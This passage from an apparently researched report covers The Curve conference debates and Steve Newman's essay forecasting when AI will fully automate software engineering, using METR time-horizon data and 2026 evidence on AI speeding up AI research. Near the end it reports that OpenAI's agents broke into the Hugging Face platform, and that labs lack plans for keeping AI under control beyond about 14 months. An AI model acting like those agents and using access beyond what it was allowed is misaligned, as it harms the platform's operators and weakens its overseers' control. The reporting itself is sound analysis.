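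Leicht's diagnosis explains only part of this. Much of the opposition came from unions, consumer advocates and a privacy group, which were on neither side of the bargain. They would have stayed opposed even if the accelerationists and safety advocates at Lighthaven had trusted each other completely.

### Unlikely allies and transparency

In the Second Thoughts compilation, Jack Clark, Anthropic's head of policy, saw a different possible coalition, between Bay Area alignment researchers and the hard right. He noted that both worry AI could damage society so badly that people should be very careful about how they deploy it. Pariser's account suggests there was an audience for this, since the most crowded session of the conference was an interview with Joe Allen, who opposes most AI from what Pariser calls a somewhat apocalyptic Christian point of view.

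Clark's coalition would compete with Leicht's. Leicht wanted safety advocates to join forces with accelerationists against growing hostility to technology, and warned against stirring up a populist backlash. An alliance with Allen's side would draw on that hostility. Its members might also want different things from a law, since many safety researchers hope for powerful AI that people can control, while Allen objects to much of what that AI would be used for.

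Sabrina Ross, a privacy and AI policy director at Meta, found agreement on transparency. "Doomers" and "bloomers", she wrote, often start from the same facts and differ over pace, control and trust. The fearful value transparency because it helps to catch early signs of danger, and the hopeful because it builds the trust that leads people to adopt AI. Transparency rules would bind Meta, and Ross doesn't say what it should have to disclose. The joint statement in Asterisk is more specific. It calls for mandatory disclosure of developers' safety measures, regular independent audits, stronger protection for whistleblowers and legal safe harbours for outside researchers.

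Disclosing dangers may carry legal risks even for companies willing to do it. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, the text of his closing talk, Clark (2025) compared people facing AI to a child frightened by shapes in a dark bedroom. According to Pariser, when a questioner asked why he was building something that scared him, Clark said that Anthropic hoped to prompt regulation by revealing the dangers it found. He acknowledged that this might also expose the company to lawsuits, and raised the idea of a liability shield. Critics of the industry could support transparency but oppose such a shield.

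### What other attendees saw

Mowshowitz confirms the friendly mood described in the guest posts. He wrote that accelerationists and worried people mostly got along, and that he rarely heard anyone call an opponent evil. He was less reassured about government. Pariser, who saw little of a session with senior Biden and Trump advisers, had heard that the advisers largely agreed. Mowshowitz also noticed continuity between the two administrations, but he sensed politely understated alarm about issues including electricity supply, recruiting foreign talent and selling advanced chips to China.

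Mowshowitz and Lambert came away with nearly opposite impressions of what people believed. Lambert thought everyone was convinced that AGI was coming soon, and that AI 2027 had become the standard frame for debate, with people accepting its order of events and arguing about the dates. Mowshowitz was struck by how many sessions rested on an unstated assumption that AI would stop improving before it changed the world very much. He counted a talk by Josh Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, among them, even though Achiam predicts in *The Challenge of the Intelligence Age* that AI will affect every part of human experience. The two men had chosen different sessions. Lambert spent the weekend debating timelines, while Mowshowitz avoided the subject and once walked away from a conversation when timelines came up.

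Lambert also noticed that hardly anyone talked about how the models work or how companies train them. China came up often, but mostly in connection with chips. Lambert had expected more interest in China's open models, which he fears could become the global standard.

Lee noticed that few guests considered AI practically useless, although he appeared on a panel with Marcus, who wants companies to build specialised tools instead of general-purpose models. Toner wanted to hear more from people with long experience of building military equipment, developing new foods or running laboratory experiments, who could tell those who expect fast progress where practical work gets stuck.

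## After the 2025 conference: Newman's case against early full automation

In autumn 2025, Second Thoughts published *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks*, the essay Newman had announced when he introduced Pariser's report. In it, he argues that AI probably won't fully automate software engineering until the 2030s. He doesn't mention The Curve, so the essay doesn't show that anything he heard there persuaded him, but he does take a side in the dispute over timelines between Kapoor and Kokotajlo at the conference. Many forecasts of very rapid progress, including AI 2027, depend on automated coding, and Newman thinks they underestimate how hard it is.

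### What one task teaches about the next

Forecasters often list the tasks in a job, check which ones AI can do and estimate when it will be able to do the rest. Newman thinks this misses much of what makes a large project hard. A programmer who finishes one piece of a project may also come to understand the existing software a little better, or find a handy way to test it. Twenty such small hints may eventually lead them to rethink the whole design. If a company hands each piece to a separate AI agent and discards the agent's memory afterwards, it loses all of that learning.

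He also rejects one argument for short timelines. On this view, an AI that can complete a month-long project must already be able to plan, divide up work and catch its own mistakes, and longer projects only require more of the same. Getting from one-week projects to two-week projects should therefore be easier than getting from one hour to two, and an AI that can manage a month may soon manage anything. Newman quotes a version of this argument from an unpublished forecast he had been asked to review, whose author expected AIs to "move through the increased horizons very quickly".

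### Writely and Scalyr

In reply, Newman draws on two of his own projects. In 2005 he, Sam Schillace and Claudia Carpenter built the first version of Writely in about four months, or one person-year of work. Newman had the difficult task of keeping a document consistent while several people edited it, and the other two struggled with buggy browser features. But the three could keep the entire system in their heads, and they dealt with problems as they arose or put them off.

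Scalyr took roughly 100 person-years of work. Its product helped find faults in complex web applications by searching huge volumes of logs, the records that software keeps of its own activity. It ran on thousands of servers, so the engineers couldn't keep up by fixing faults one at a time. They had to study a month of incidents, spot a pattern and find a single safe change that would prevent all incidents of that kind. Midway through, Scalyr's largest customer left. After months of discussion, the company decided that its real advantage was fast, cheap processing, which had been a minor detail of the original plan, and spent several years building on it. Newman writes that his 2005 self could never have done this, and that the habits that worked for Writely would often have got in the way.

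He concludes that large projects depend on abilities that AIs lacked in 2025: picking out the important details in a mass of information, continuing to learn on the job, and noticing what is and isn't working in their own methods.

Two projects from one career illustrate this argument but can't prove it, and they differ in more than size. Scalyr had a large staff, paying customers and a live service to maintain. Choosing a new strategy after losing a customer is also arguably a founder's job. A company could automate all its programming and leave such decisions to people, in which case Newman's threshold of 100 person-years is too high. The operational work is a better example, because engineers have to do it and get good at it only after years with one system.

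### The forecast

Newman bases his dates on a graph from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents. METR times skilled people on software tasks, then gives the same tasks to AI models. It then fits a curve for each model that relates the chance of success to the time a person needs, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. In simplified form, the chance is 1/(1 + (t/h)^b), where t is the human time, h is the model's time horizon (the value of t at which the chance is 50%), and b sets how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer.

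GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. Newman starts from two hours. At 2,000 working hours a year, 100 person-years is 200,000 hours, or 100,000 times as long. Reaching it takes 16.6 doublings, which Newman gives as about 16. METR's original paper found that the horizon doubled every seven months. At that rate, reaching 100 person-years would take nearly ten years, and Newman puts the date at the beginning of 2035. The paper also had preliminary evidence of a four-month doubling time, which would shorten the wait to about five and a half years.

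| Length of project | Doublings from 2 hours | At 7 months each | At 4 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month (167 hours) | 6.4 | 3.7 years | 2.1 years |
| 1 person-year (2,000 hours) | 10.0 | 5.8 years | 3.3 years |
| 100 person-years (200,000 hours) | 16.6 | 9.7 years | 5.5 years |

All these dates are for a 50% success rate. Newman thinks it might take a few more years to get from there to full competence, which at the slower pace puts automated software engineering in the late 2030s. Adjusting for real-world conditions might push that estimate later.

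Someone who sets the threshold at a month expects automation six years earlier than Newman does if doublings continue at the slower pace, and more than three years earlier at the faster one. Automation would also come sooner if each doubling were quicker than the last, as the argument Newman rejects implies. If the first took seven months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, all 16.6 would take less than five years, and even an unlimited number would take less than six.

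*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analyses METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and offers some evidence on whether doublings get easier. Tasks hardly get harder for AI as they lengthen from about 2 to 30 minutes of human time. Outside that range, each doubling adds roughly the same difficulty. AI could therefore get from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This mildly supports Newman's case, since the easy stretch came early and the data show no second one. But the tasks are far too short to show whether doublings get easier beyond a month.

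### What the 50% leaves out

On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean a model has an even chance on every two-hour task. A company that wants to hand over a whole project would need to know beforehand which kind of task it had.

The people whose work METR times are also new to the task, like a freelancer or a recent hire. METR warns that a model with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do eight hours of work for someone who knows the project well. METR's tasks are also self-contained, and a computer can grade them. The graph therefore leaves out what people learn by working on a large project, which Newman thinks matters most on such projects.

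Newman warned readers not to take his dates too seriously, because they rest on "the slender reed of a single graph from a single study". Later checks suggest the measured trend is fairly reliable. In January 2026, METR (2026) added more tasks and again found a long-run doubling time of 196 days, or about six and a half months. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found the doubling time never moved by more than 10%. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that would shift Newman's dates by less than nine months. The larger risk is in extending the trend from two hours to 200,000 hours, far beyond any task METR had used.

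### Research projects may be easier

A reader who works on language models replied under the essay that AI research may be easier to automate than software engineering as a whole. The reader wrote that the average research project lasts three or four months, that even major ones rarely take more than nine, and that research projects are easier to divide up. The reader expected that by 2028 AI could handle a project that would take two or three researchers three to six months.

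That is a project of roughly 1,000 to 3,000 hours, far smaller than Scalyr. If the reader is right, AI companies could automate much of their own research years before an AI could run a large software system, and recursive self-improvement could begin without any AI meeting Newman's threshold. Newman's essay contains a partial answer in a quotation from Lambert, who says that work once managed by one or two people at an AI laboratory now takes several coordinated teams, and that his own job is now largely predicting what will go wrong. But Lambert is describing how laboratories organise their work today, and they might organise it differently if they had thousands of AI researchers and could give each a small, separate question.

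### The trend in 2026

Kapoor and Kokotajlo had thought the size of coding tasks AI could complete might quadruple within a year, which would mean going from GPT-5's horizon to about nine hours. In early March, Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours. The estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few long tasks left that the best models couldn't do. In January, Cotra had expected the record to be about 24 hours by the end of the year.

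METR has since added much longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented the new results in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. A 40-hour week is about 17 times GPT-5's horizon. The comparison is inexact because the tasks changed, but the horizon has clearly more than quadrupled.

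This is evidence that Newman's dates are too late. Doubling every seven months from August 2025 would have given a horizon of about 10 hours by November 2026, and doubling every four months would have given about 31. Going from 40 hours to 100 person-years takes 12.3 more doublings. At 3.6 months each, they would end in the middle of 2030, before any allowance for reliability. Even if his threshold is right, his main estimate could be about five years too late.

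Newman's judgement of OpenAI's plans is also out of date. He wrote that the company's goal of a true automated AI researcher by March 2028 was "unambiguously inconsistent with the observed trend". If the 3.6-month pace holds, the horizon will be about 870 hours by then, or five months of one person's work, which is close to the smaller projects the reader had in mind. In *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, OpenAI said it had met its earlier goal of a "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks lasting a few days, and was making strong progress towards the researcher.

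### Judgement and real work

The results support Newman's case more on tasks where a computer can't check the answer. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor said he wasn't surprised. In June, METR (2026) had tried Claude Mythos 5 on a more open-ended research problem and found that the model made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on. METR thought it probably couldn't fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks.

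AI companies' records of their own work show a similar gap. In November, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. That success rate implies a horizon of around three hours, compared with about 40 hours on METR's tasks. The agents handle 79% of checks on training runs but fail 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the software that runs finished models.

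Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, made a similar comparison at an 80% success rate. Horizons extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured internally, and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or a year and a half at the current pace. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolated ones. If that continues, the delay will lengthen, in line with Newman's suspicion that real-world conditions might push his dates back. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports a similar result from Epoch AI, which tried six models on its own staff's work and found that none met the standard it expects of an employee.

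The evidence from paid freelance work is more mixed. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent initially scored 2.5%. Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. Because these are whole projects, the rise is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI can do tasks but not combine them. Still, a freelance client decides what is wanted, and the work usually ends on delivery, with no need to keep the result running for ten years.

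The company Axiom Math describes a much larger project in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026). It reports that dozens of agents took 24 days to write a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, a result in algebra whose human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. The agents also exposed errors in the published arguments. So size alone doesn't stop AI from finishing a project. But the agents followed a proof that mathematicians had already written, a program could check each step, and Axiom's staff directed the work. Scalyr's engineers had no existing plan to follow, and no program could have checked whether they had chosen the right strategy.

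### Writing the code and leading the research

When Newman wrote the essay, people were already disputing a claim that AI wrote 90% of the code at one leading company. Pariser heard the claim from a senior lab official at the 2025 conference, but another attendee called it "a bit of a canard" because labs are unusually good at adapting models to their own needs. A reader told Newman that AI also wrote over 90% of their code but hadn't sped up their work, because typing code had never taken much of their time.

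In a securities filing in October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September. The company also estimates, using ratings from its own models, that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision. Newman would predict this gap, because someone still has to decide what the code is for. But the share of research and development that Claude led was below 1% in February, and such a rapid rise makes it risky to assume that people will keep that role for long.

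Newman wrote that he was "somewhat bearish on drastic effects from partial automation" and left the subject for another day, but it now looks more important than full automation. In September 2026, OpenAI said its agents do three days' work for every day its human researchers do, according to Kahn (2026) in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined in more detail how much this speeds up progress. Its central finding, as summarised by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution probably explains most of the increase.

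This is the strongest evidence against Newman, because it suggests that AI can speed up its own development considerably while people still lead the projects. His forecast extends a trend at a constant rate and leaves out this kind of feedback. Cotra (2026) says in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation of the speed-up leads to superintelligence within a year. Outsiders can't check the finding properly, though, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. METR also says much of that evidence was open to several interpretations.

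### Newman since the essay, and The Curve in 2026

In *Hyperproductivity*, published on 19 November 2025, Newman (2025) described teams of programmers who reportedly "enter takeoff" with AI agents, getting more done each week with no apparent limit. He called their way of working astonishing, exhilarating and exhausting. This view of partial automation is more enthusiastic than the one in the projects essay, but it is compatible with his argument about full automation, since people still run these teams. Newman has also used AI to build software for himself, closer in scale to Writely than to Scalyr, which he discusses in Cognitive Revolution's *Vibe-Coding an Attention Firewall, w/ Steve Newman, creator of The Curve*.

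Newman doesn't appear to have published a revised forecast in 2026, or his own report on that year's conference, held on 2–4 October. In his opening remarks there, which Pariser quotes, he acknowledged how fast the field is moving: "It's becoming impossible for any one of us to make sense of developments."

Many of Newman's guests had much shorter timelines than the one in his essay. Pariser attended a panel that began with a scenario for 2027, in which agents write most of the code early in the year, run most of the experiments by midyear and set the research agenda by the end. Most people Pariser spoke to seemed to believe it. A friend at a major laboratory told him that the companies had plans for keeping AI under control for the next 14 months, but that nobody had a reasonable plan for after that.

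Some speakers wanted to limit how intelligent AI is allowed to become, according to Newsroom America's *At The Curve, Calls to Cap How Smart AI Is* (2026), which summarises a report by Platformer. They spoke under the Chatham House rule and gave few details. Platformer linked the new urgency partly to OpenAI's and Anthropic's accounts of their progress towards recursive self-improvement, and partly to a break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July.

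The year before, Toner had argued that AI's abilities might stay uneven. She now described a "minimum viable superintelligence" that could work alone for long periods and keep learning. Pariser reports that she expected it in perhaps five to ten years, without any extraordinary breakthrough. She wasn't sure it would matter if such a system never learned to braid a child's hair. Meeting Newman's threshold might not matter either, since an AI that couldn't have led Scalyr might still outperform people at enough other things to give whoever controlled it enormous power.
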